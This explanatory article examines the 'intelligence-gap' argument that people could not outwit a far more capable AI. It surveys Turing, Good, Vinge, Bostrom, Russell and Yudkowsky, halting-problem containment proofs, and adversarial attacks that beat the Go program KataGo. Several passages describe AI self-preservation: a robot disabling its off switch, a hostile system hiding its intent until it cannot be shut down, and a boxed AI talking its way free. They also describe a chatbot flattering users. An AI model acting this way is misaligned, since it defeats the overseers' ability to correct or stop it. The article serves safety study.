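# Could People Outwit an AI Much More Intelligent Than They Are? The Intelligence-Gap Argument for Caution

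## What is the intelligence-gap argument?

The intelligence-gap argument is a line of reasoning in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It concludes that if an AI system becomes far more capable than people, nobody should count on outwitting it. People who make the argument reject the hope of tricking the system, for instance by cutting its power at the right moment, keeping it in a sealed room or feeding it false information. They also reject the hope that the system would defeat itself because a design flaw would lead it into a mistake that people could see coming. Such hopes appear among AI researchers as well as in films. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), wrote that perhaps the most common response among AI researchers is that people can always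 just switch the machine off.

Two terms are useful from the start. The *intelligence gap* is the difference in ability between an AI system and the people who would oversee or oppose it, across the tasks that decide the outcome. A *foreseeable blunder* is a mistake that people can predict in advance and plan around, as opposed to one that they notice only afterwards. The argument then runs as follows:

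1. An AI system may come to exceed people widely in the abilities that decide outcomes.
2. People should not expect such a system to make foreseeable blunders.
3. The system's aims may conflict with people's aims.
4. In a conflict, the system's advantage in ability would carry over into real outcomes.
5. Safety must therefore not depend on outwitting the system.

Steps 1 and 3 are possibilities that need only be likely enough to plan for. A reader can accept them without being certain that such a system will arrive, or that it will be *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The argument depends mostly on steps 2 and 4. Step 5 is a rule about what to rely on, and it neither forbids building such a system nor predicts disaster. An AI system that shared people's aims would satisfy the rule however wide the gap, since nobody would need to outwit it.

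Evidence can count against one step without weakening the others. Step 1 depends partly on whether people currently outwit AI systems or the reverse. Step 2 requires a reason to expect a smarter system to avoid mistakes that people can foresee, and it would be weakened if programs far above human level still blundered badly. It also matters whether more capable systems fail at random or in a consistent direction, because random errors may ruin a system's own plans, while consistent pursuit of the wrong aim is the conflict that step 3 describes. Step 4 depends on how large a handicap superior skill can overcome, and on whether greater intelligence brings control at all. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that it necessarily does. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide, he asked whether a supercomputer might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse. Step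 5 depends largely on whether people would have AI help and early warnings, and then on how much caution the remaining gap justifies, which could extend to limits on how capable AI systems are allowed to become.

### What "more intelligent" means

Intelligence here means the ability to choose actions that achieve goals. The definition leaves out consciousness and likeness to a human mind because neither determines whose goals are achieved. *Advanced agent properties*, an article about the theory of advanced AI on the website Arbital, illustrates this with a machine that is building a Dyson sphere (a vast structure around a star that collects its energy). Even if a philosophy student proves that a deterministic machine can never be truly intelligent, what people call the machine makes no difference to what it can do.

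Ability in this sense varies by domain. A careful child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can play it better, and the gap in that domain is zero. But Arbital points out that a real opponent might take a bribe or lose concentration, and the contest then involves more than the game itself. The size of the gap therefore depends on what counts as part of the task.

A *superintelligence* is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all domains that matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word in roughly this sense in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and did not count the chess program Deep Fritz as one because it was smart only at chess. Under Arbital's stricter definition, a superintelligence outperforms every human on every cognitive problem.

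The argument needs less than either. It needs only a system that leads in enough of the abilities that decide a conflict. *Superintelligence 8* summarises Bostrom's list of six such abilities: improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. A system would not have to start with all six. One very good at AI research might give itself the social skills it lacked, and one good at making money could pay people to do what it could not.

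Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, objected in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that the comparison is confused, because intelligence is "not a single dimension" and "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, and a pocket calculator far outperforms people at arithmetic. Kelly added the engineer's maxim that no design can be best at everything, because improving it in one respect makes it worse in another. Machines have long beaten human bodies at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

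Russell gave two replies. The first is that a machine could exceed people in every relevant dimension, which would make it smarter even by Kelly's standard. But Russell did not think he needed so strong an assumption, and his second reply does not depend on it. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even on tasks made for people, such as recalling sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans would therefore not be smarter than chimpanzees. Russell called this "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, who survive only because people allow it.

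Kelly is right that minds cannot be ranked in a single order. One mind is smarter than another without qualification only if it scores at least as high on every ability, and in most pairs each mind will score higher on something. But Russell's chimpanzees show that a conflict can still be lopsided, because only some abilities affect the outcome. The engineer's maxim about trade-offs does not help Kelly much either. Trade-offs limit what a designer can get from a given budget of computing power and effort, but they do not stop a system with a far larger budget from beating one with a smaller budget on every ability that matters.

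Part of the objection still holds, though. An uneven system may be weak at some tasks, and an opponent who finds one can try to make the outcome depend on it, just as the squirrel wins if the contest is about acorns. A commenter on the Arbital article made a related point, that the main difficulties may lie with intermediate systems, which are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. This is why the definition of the intelligence gap refers to the tasks that decide the outcome, which the contestants can partly influence.

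### Putting a number on a gap

Within a single game, a single scale works fairly well. Chess players use the Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo. It is a score of playing strength in which the difference between two ratings gives the expected result of a game. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

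where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0.

| Rating difference D | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 |

The ratio of the two players' expected scores is 10^(D/400), where D is the difference in their ratings. It grows tenfold with every 400 rating points, from 10 to 1 at a difference of 400 to 100 to 1 at 800. An expected score differs from a chance of winning because a draw counts as half a win. An average score of 0.91 over a hundred games could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws, in which case the weaker player never wins.

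The formula is unreliable at very large rating gaps. At a gap of 1,200, it predicts that the weaker player will score one point in about a thousand games, but players that far apart hardly ever play that many. Their ratings are usually linked only through a chain of opponents in between, so the prediction assumes that advantages add up along the chain. Draws can also make the prediction wrong, because if the weaker player knows how to hold a draw, the stronger player's average score levels off below 1, however strong they become. And a rating summarises results against a player's usual opponents, so it doesn't show how the player would do against someone who had spent months looking for their particular weaknesses.

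All of this affects the far end of the curve, which covers the weaker side's rare wins. Anyone hoping to trick a superior system would be relying on those wins. The Elo formula is a good guide to the weaker side's chances when the gap is moderate, but a poor one when the gap is huge. Outside games, there is no such rating for abilities like strategy or persuasion.

### From Turing to the present

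The argument is about as old as the computer. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing considered what would follow if machines came to think more intelligently than people do. In a passage quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he allowed that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but expected the species to feel greatly humbled even so. Turing left open whether the off switch would work, although Russell takes the passage to mean that he put little faith in it. He was less reserved in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, where he told listeners to expect the machines to take control at some stage.

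The mathematician I. J. Good described how the gap might open in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper begins with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. In a passage that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, Good added that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but only if it were "docile enough" to explain to them how to stay in charge of it. This is a large proviso, because Good expected the method of control to come from the machine itself,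 which presupposes the docility that people would want the method to guarantee.

Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, criticized the idea of keeping such a machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine a person confined to a house, with only a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, Vinge argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. At that ratio, five years of the prisoner's thinking take less than three minutes outside. The prisoner's only advantage is speed, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". He thought that better thinking was a different matter, since a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years might never reach a single human insight. The thought experiment shows how much an advantage in speed could help,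 but not what better thinking could add. It also assumes that the jailers read the advice and act on it.

They could refuse, but then they would gain nothing from the AI. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) describes a machine kept deep in a cave, with no internet connection and only trained security experts to talk to, and calls it "possibly safe but definitely useless". If people ask it for a cure for cancer and accept the answer, they will be mass-producing a chemical the machine designed and injecting it into millions of patients.

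Bostrom made the point about blunders explicit in his 2014 book, which contains a scenario in which an AI system seizes power. One condition of the scenario is that the system does not adopt a plan so stupid that present-day people can foresee its failure. Bostrom remarked that this rules out many science-fiction stories in which humans triumph. An endnote allows that the system might still fail, for example because it rationally took a gamble with poor odds. In that case it should at least judge the odds without bias, and people should not be able to think of a better gamble that it has overlooked. Step 2 of the argument turns this condition from a rule for writing scenarios into a claim about what to expect. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), sets out other premises of Bostrom's wider case. One is that a superintelligence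 would have the means to bring any resources on Earth under its control, which corresponds to step 4. Another is the orthogonality thesis, that a system's cognitive abilities do not determine its final goals. This supports step 3 because it means that intelligence alone would not ensure good aims.

Russell's argument centres on the conflict of aims. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. This can go wrong without any malice in the machine, because people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), Russell described a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. It has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, had argued that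 machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replied that nobody has to build it in, because staying in operation is a subgoal of almost any objective.

Russell also argued that people can no more "just switch it off" than they can beat AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players, just by putting stones on the right squares. The advice is correct but leaves out the whole difficulty, which is that the other side is also choosing its moves. Russell's proposal shows what it would mean to take step 5 seriously. He wants machines that aim to realise human values but remain uncertain about what those values are. Such a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch, because a person reaching for the switch would be evidence that the machine was about to do something wrong, so nobody would have to outwit it. Engineers may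 not be able to build such a machine, though Russell judged the problem "feasible but not easy".

The most pessimistic version of the argument appears in a recent book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. A reviewer for Lawfare considered the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three questions they had not settled: how hard it is to give AI the right aims, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

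## Why expect a smarter system to avoid mistakes that people can foresee?

The second step of the argument rests on a simple thought. If people can see a mistake coming, a much smarter system should be able to see it too, and then it will not make the mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave this thought an exact form in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. An *efficient agent*, relative to a given observer and domain, makes no error that the observer can systematically predict. The definition covers both beliefs and plans:

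- An agent has *epistemic efficiency* if the observer cannot predict in which direction its estimates will be wrong.
- An agent has *instrumental efficiency* if its strategy always achieves at least as much, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of.

An efficient agent can still be wrong, even badly wrong, as long as the observer could not have predicted how. Efficiency also depends on the observer. Yudkowsky advises an ordinary person to treat a modern chess program as efficient because that person will never find a better move by studying the board, though an international grandmaster with hours to think might.

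### Correcting an estimate

Even a superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But anyone who claims to know that its estimate will be 10% too high must have a reason, perhaps that systems of this kind always overlook some other element in the star. If the system can follow the same reasoning, it can remove the predicted error by dividing its estimate by 1.1.

Probability theory has an exact version of this. Let X be the true number, K everything the system knows, and m = E[X | K] the system's estimate, which is the average value of X given K. Let J be what the observer knows. If J is part of K, then

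E[X − m | J] = E[X | J] − E[E[X | K] | J] = 0

so the observer's best guess about the system's error is zero. The second equality is the law of iterated expectations: someone who knows less, asked to guess what a better-informed person will estimate, can do no better than give their own estimate. The law describes an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing time and the same starting assumptions as the observer. Real systems are not like that.

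Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, looked for a counterpart that would hold for limited reasoners. They call it the principle of unpredictable errors. Their running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101, 102 and so on up to 120. Without calculating any of the digits, the sensible guess is 4.5 for each, or 90 in all. The true sum is 78, so the guess is 12 too high, but someone who hasn't calculated the digits has no reason to expect it to be too high rather than too low.

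Yudkowsky's main real-world comparison is with share prices. Anyone who thinks they can use public information to reliably predict 10% moves over a month in the shares of America's largest listed companies is almost certainly mistaken. The market can be wrong, and prices sometimes fall sharply, but people cannot reliably say when. Yudkowsky argues that we should be at least as sceptical of someone who claims to out-predict an efficient agent as an economist would be of an uncle who boasts that he foresaw a rise in General Motors shares.

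The comparison supports only the half of the definition that concerns estimates. Prices do not choose plans, and Yudkowsky points out that nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a market and get a nuclear plant design that no person could improve. The companies behind the prices aren't efficient either. A share price often rises just after a company fires its chief executive, because many traders had known for years that keeping that person was a mistake but had no way to profit from correcting it. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* notes that no known method combines people's strategic skill in the way that markets combine forecasts, and cites the chess game that Garry Kasparov won against "The World".

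The case of the chief executive also shows why share prices are hard to beat. Thousands of traders look for pricing errors, and whoever finds one makes money by trading in a way that corrects it. An AI system doesn't contain a similar group of competing error-finders by default. Training, a habit of checking its own work, or something else would have to find and remove its errors, and the comparison with markets gives no reason to think this would work equally well.

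### Improving a plan

The same reasoning applies to plans. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. Suppose someone argues that the system will follow plan X, and someone else thinks of plan Y, which would yield more paperclips. Then the system will not choose X, unless Y has a hidden flaw or X is better than it looks. It may not choose Y either, since it may have found a plan better than both.

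People should not expect a hostile system to show its intentions early, while they can still switch it off, if they can see that it would do better by waiting until they no longer can. A plan to outwit the system by catching it early depends on it overlooking something that people quickly noticed.

Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* suggests picturing a time machine that checks every possible output and always produces the one that leads to the most paperclips. The metaphor exaggerates what a real system could do, since a time machine could also find any encryption key at once. It is meant to keep people from imagining a mind they might persuade, and to remove quirks of character from their predictions. A chess program from 1985 might have had a visible tendency to move its queen, which an opponent could exploit. By 2015, an ordinary player could no longer detect any such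 habit without a machine's help, and could explain a move only by saying that it probably led to a win.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

People can still make predictions about a smarter opponent that avoids every mistake they can foresee. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, named after Vernor Vinge, describes being unable to predict a smarter agent's actions while still being able to predict that it will reach its goal. Someone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not predict every move, but they knew that it would try to win, and they could predict the result of a game far better than any move in it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a newer program as their example in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds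 It website. They could not foresee the moves of Stockfish 17, but could easily foresee that it would beat them.

Deep Blue can be compared with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, its human opponent writes down how likely every legal move is. RandomBlue picks its move at random, using those same probabilities. The person therefore makes the same forecast for each program's next move but expects different results from the game. If Deep Blue makes a move that the person thought very unlikely, such as giving away its queen, the person should expect to lose sooner, because the move probably gives it an advantage that the person missed, whereas if RandomBlue gives away its queen, the person should expect to win sooner. People can hold these different expectations because they cannot calculate everything that follows from the rules of chess. An ideal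 reasoner with unlimited computing power could not hold them, since it could work out the likely result from the probabilities of the moves.

Anyone who saw a hostile AI system do something that looked stupid would have to decide which of the two programs it resembled. In chess, they could tell from thousands of earlier games. In a real conflict they would have no such record, and an observer who had merely assumed that the system was brilliant could explain away any blunder as a trap. A surprising move wouldn't prove that the system was brilliant either. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a program weaker than people overall can still surprise them if it searches among options that people find hard to explore.

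### Small, solved domains

The reasoning does not extend to games that people already play perfectly, such as noughts and crosses, where a superintelligence could do no more than draw and its opponent could often predict its moves. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that a task can also be so hard that even a superintelligence could not become very good at it. In both cases, a superintelligence has little room to outperform people.

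An advantage in intelligence therefore needs a *rich domain*, which Alignment Forum defines as one with too many irregular possibilities for people to search and with rules that don't let them easily prove that some outcome is out of reach. This suggests that people could defend themselves without trickery by confining the contest to a domain they have solved. But as with the opponent who takes a bribe, it is difficult to keep the contest within that domain. Arbital imagines a program that turns some of its transistors into a radio, reaches the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

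### What the reasoning depends on

The hydrogen-atom example works because the system can follow the observer's reasoning and act on it. To do that, a system must have the same information as the observer, be able to form the same hypotheses, notice that the question arises, and be both able and motivated to correct itself, and it could fail to meet any of these conditions.

The most obvious reason a smarter system might still make such mistakes is that it lacks information people have. Two patients may have almost identical chest X-rays, but a doctor who has examined both patients may know which one has a collapsed lung. A program given only the images cannot correct its diagnosis as the doctor would, because it lacks the information the doctor used. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) concludes that where people know things that are missing from the training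 data, there is reason to believe that no learning algorithm, however sophisticated, can make their expertise unnecessary.

A trick is an attempt to make sure that people know something the system doesn't. Yudkowsky's reasoning doesn't show that a system would see through a trap that people had kept secret. But the system could work out that its opponents had probably set some traps and choose a plan that would survive most of them, much as a general who doesn't know where the mines are can go round the minefield. So a secret is useful to people only if the system can't easily guard against all secrets of that kind.

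The next condition concerns the range of ideas the system can form. Yudkowsky accepts that people would make better predictions than the agent if the truth sometimes lay in hypotheses that people could form and the agent couldn't. Something like this happens in chess. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) note that many advanced engines still struggle to judge certain positions that human experts find relatively easy, and they suggest that the engines' narrow way of reasoning is the cause.

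A system can also have all the information and ideas it needs and still not apply them. The estimator that guessed 90 for the sum of digits could have used arithmetic to get the correct answer, 78, and someone who had done the sums could have predicted its error exactly. Any system with limited time has to choose what to think about, so it can miss a mistake because nothing prompted it to check. Greater intelligence helps a system choose what to check, but does not give it time to check everything.

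Finally, a system may leave a bias in place even after it has detected it. Sometimes the correction is too hard to compute. For one estimation problem, Christiano and colleagues proved that computing a linear estimate whose errors are uncorrelated with a small set of simple predictors is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast method. People face the same limit, so it favours them only if they happen to have a shortcut. In other cases the system may have no motive to correct the bias. A chatbot trained to give answers that users like might keep overpraising their work even if it could calculate by how much. But this kind of failure offers people little hope in a conflict, because the system has every reason to correct a mistake that would stop it from achieving its own goals.

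### Does being smarter guarantee efficiency?

One commenter on Yudkowsky's page offered a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task. The first premise is that an AI system will not knowingly be biased. The second is that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at predicting the errors left in its own predictions. If people could predict such an error, the system could predict it too and would already have corrected it, so no error that people can predict would remain.

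The proof fails because "better than people at predicting its own errors" has two meanings. It could mean better on average. Suppose a system makes a hundred estimates, each with a bias. It detects and corrects 95 of the biases, while people working alone would have detected 60. The system is far better at the task, yet people may still be able to predict some of the five remaining errors. The phrase could also mean that the system does at least as well as people in every case. The proof is then valid, but its second premise already contains the conclusion.

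*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) showed that an algorithm can outperform an expert overall even though the expert has useful information that the algorithm lacks. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) sorted cases into groups within which no algorithm of a chosen class could usefully tell one case from another, then checked whether an expert's judgement still tracked the outcomes inside a group. They proved that where it does, a simple formula based on the expert's judgement beats every algorithm in the class on that group, apart from a small allowance for imperfect sorting. In their X-ray task, the algorithms were more accurate than the doctors on average, but the doctors' judgement improved on the algorithms' predictions for nearly 30% of the patients, a group that could be identified in advance.

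These algorithms were narrow and saw only part of what the doctors saw, so we can't use the result to predict how a superintelligence would perform. But it does show that the commenter's inference is invalid. LessWrong's *relative ability*, a ranking of ability levels, also allows that a program with "strange weak spots" can be far above human level and still not efficient. Superhuman Go programs are an example, since amateurs have beaten them.

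There is also a mathematical reason why no system could be efficient at everything. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that an unrestricted class of tasks includes problems that no algorithm can solve in general, so a claim of universal ability has to specify a set of tasks. Panigrahy and Sharan go further and construct a task that people can do but a system cannot, provided that the system never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer, and the people trust that it is never wrong. The task is to say whether a certain program always stops. In the simplest version, the program asks the system whether the program itself always stops. If the system answers yes, the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. A system that is never wrong cannot answer yes, so the program does stop. People who trust the system can prove this, but the system can never give the correct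 answer.

This is little help to anyone hoping to outwit an AI system. The system only declines to answer one question, built from its own code, and that isn't a blunder. The people's proof also depends on their trusting the system completely, which they would be unlikely to do in a conflict. A person has the same problem when asked to state truthfully whether their next word will be "no".

The commenter's proof survives only as a claim about likelihood. If many people can easily foresee a mistake, a far more capable system has probably found it too, so the foreseeable errors that remain should tend to be rare and to occur where people have private information or an unusual way of looking at the problem. This expectation is reasonable, but it is weaker than efficiency.

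### What the halting problem does and does not show

Another attempted proof makes no assumption about efficiency. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that the mathematics of computation makes it impossible to contain a superintelligence. The paper attracted wide press coverage when a journal published it in 2021. It relies on Alan Turing's result about the *halting problem*, which is that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

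The proof assumes that a perfect harm detector exists and shows that it could solve the halting problem.

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm can examine any program and its input and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm only if it gets past its first stage, which happens exactly when T stops.
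4. So Harm, applied to the new program, would reveal whether T stops. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Harm therefore cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program on any input. They conclude that nobody can compute whether it will do harm.

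The mathematics is correct, but it has very little to do with intelligence. The harmful program in step 2 can be extremely simple. As Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't lead to a nuclear war, and people use their phones anyway. A wider intelligence gap also doesn't make the halting problem harder. A superintelligence couldn't solve it either, so it would face the same limit in predicting the programs that people write.

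The result also concerns a procedure that must work for every program, whereas engineers need to know about the one they are building. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER adds that designers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program too, yet nobody concludes that people are inherently unpredictable. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the impossibility for arbitrary systems and argue for building AI from components already proved safe. One of their designs checks every output and replaces any that the checker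 rejects with a harmless default. This works if the AI always stops and the checker correctly identifies harmful outputs, and they admit that defining such a checker is the main difficulty.

Alfonseca and colleagues also set a very demanding standard for containment. They require a control strategy that blocks the machine when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A strategy that may err on the side of caution is easier to achieve, since it can block every action it cannot prove safe within an hour. The halting problem does not rule out such a strategy, but it does imply that the strategy will sometimes block harmless actions. If the machine's proposals are too complicated to prove anything about, it may block nearly all of them. AI systems are still hard to predict in practice, as CSER stresses, but the obstacle there is complexity, which people can try to reduce.

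### Does the case for caution need efficiency?

Yudkowsky writes on the same page that no instrumentally efficient agents are known outside very limited domains, and that even chess programs far stronger than any human sometimes make moves that look like mistakes and really are mistakes. Expecting an AI to be efficient across the whole real world means extrapolating from a few games and, more loosely, from share prices.

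The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that few arguments about superintelligence rest on epistemic efficiency. He took the term to mean roughly "smarter in every way", while the systems people worry about are usually smarter only in some ways. He thought that crossing that threshold fundamentally changes how hard it is for people to do anything useful, but not the safety problem or the economic value of AI. He even thought that assuming a system is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier.

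Yudkowsky replied that efficiency is extremely plausible given enough cognitive power. It is also a short answer to anyone who predicts that a powerful AI will pursue a goal in one way when people can see a better way. But he granted that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption" for the conclusion at hand. He also said that an AI that is not efficient in any domain is irrelevant, because it could not even play superhuman chess. This goes too far, because by his own account chess programs were superhuman while still making mistakes that people could recognise.

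Christiano is right that a system can do great harm while making plenty of foreseeable mistakes elsewhere. But outwitting a system is closely tied to efficiency, the one measure he exempted. People can never improve on a fully efficient system's choices, so they cannot outwit it by finding a mistake in them. The argument doesn't need full efficiency, though. The system only has to be unlikely to miss the particular point on which a human plan depends. The LessWrong ranking places this ability well below efficiency, at the level of exceptionally competent people, since a system that good will probably see most of the strategies that a person sees. People who rely on a blunder therefore need a specific reason to expect it, such as information the system cannot get or a weakness they have already tested.

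## Can a system far above human level still blunder badly?

The best-documented weakness of this kind is in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. By 2022 KataGo was far stronger than any human professional. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, even though it played Go so poorly that human amateurs could beat it.

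In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo, first developed by David Wu, learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates how promising each move in a position is and how likely KataGo is to win. A search then uses these estimates to look ahead, and each step of the search counts as one *visit*. Without search, the network plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it uses 4,096 visits per move.

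### How the attack worked

Wang and colleagues trained an *adversarial policy*, a way of playing that is found by searching for one particular opponent's weaknesses and is often poor against anyone else. They started with an untrained network and had it play against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not look inside it. This let the adversary predict KataGo's replies fairly well when it searched ahead. Because it would have learned very little from losing every game, it first faced early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough.

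The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both sides pass. It induced KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in KataGo's settings. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and was trained with only 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

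They then trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training took. This one exploits a blunder in KataGo's play on the board. It sets up a group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones join into a large ring. Then it surrounds the ring from outside. A ring can be captured like any other group once the empty points next to it are filled. A human player would see the danger and save the ring, but KataGo plays elsewhere. For most of the game KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

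Letting KataGo search longer helped, but not much. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. It won 82% at a million visits and still won 72% at ten million, which is more than two thousand times as much search as in the first test. Those last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the margin of error is about twelve percentage points either way. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The extra search probably helped so little because it relies on the same network that misjudges the ring.

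### A trick that a person can play

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and it did much worse against two other superhuman programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Even these win rates are remarkable, because the adversary loses to amateurs.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, did far better. Pelrine worked out the adversary's strategy from records of its games, then used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. The strategy also worked against KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 visits per move, and other players have since used it against several more programs.

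The blunder is therefore simple enough for a person to understand and exploit, but people had not foreseen it before a machine found it. Many Go players had been using KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness earlier.

### Why it was hard to cure

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. The old adversary's results fell steadily, until it lost all 50 games against a newer KataGo that used only 32 visits of search per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program, adding about half as much training as it had already had. It then won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, using a slightly different version of the same trick.

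In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) asked whether a more determined effort would do better. They tested later versions of KataGo, which had practised against ring positions for at least twice as long. They also ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo.

Tseng and colleagues' remaining defence was a new program that replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail for large groups. Tseng and colleagues estimated that the new program reached the level of the top human players,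 and it won two of three games against professionals.

All three defences held up well against the original adversary, but new adversaries beat them:

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
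| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the last adversary of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exposed a new kind of blunder. *Beyond the Board* (2024), an account of the study by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then tries to recapture. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a marker for every move the rule forbids.

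The ring attacks look much the same to a person. One ring is larger, another has fewer stones inside it, and the defence is about equally easy in every case. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had practised against and then misjudged the next variant. The vision transformer had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practises only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so the opponent will neither set up the trick nor punish the mistake.

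The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won hardly any at 4,096, and none of the defended programs had much trouble with an attack that didn't change. In the arms race, the newest version of either KataGo or the adversary could usually beat all the earlier versions of its opponent.

### Strong on average, weak at worst

*Average-case strength* is how well a system does against ordinary opponents, and *worst-case strength* is how well it does against an opponent chosen to exploit it. If s(q) is the system's expected score against opponent q, then

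average-case strength = the mean of s(q) over the usual opponents

worst-case strength = the lowest s(q) over every opponent an attacker could find

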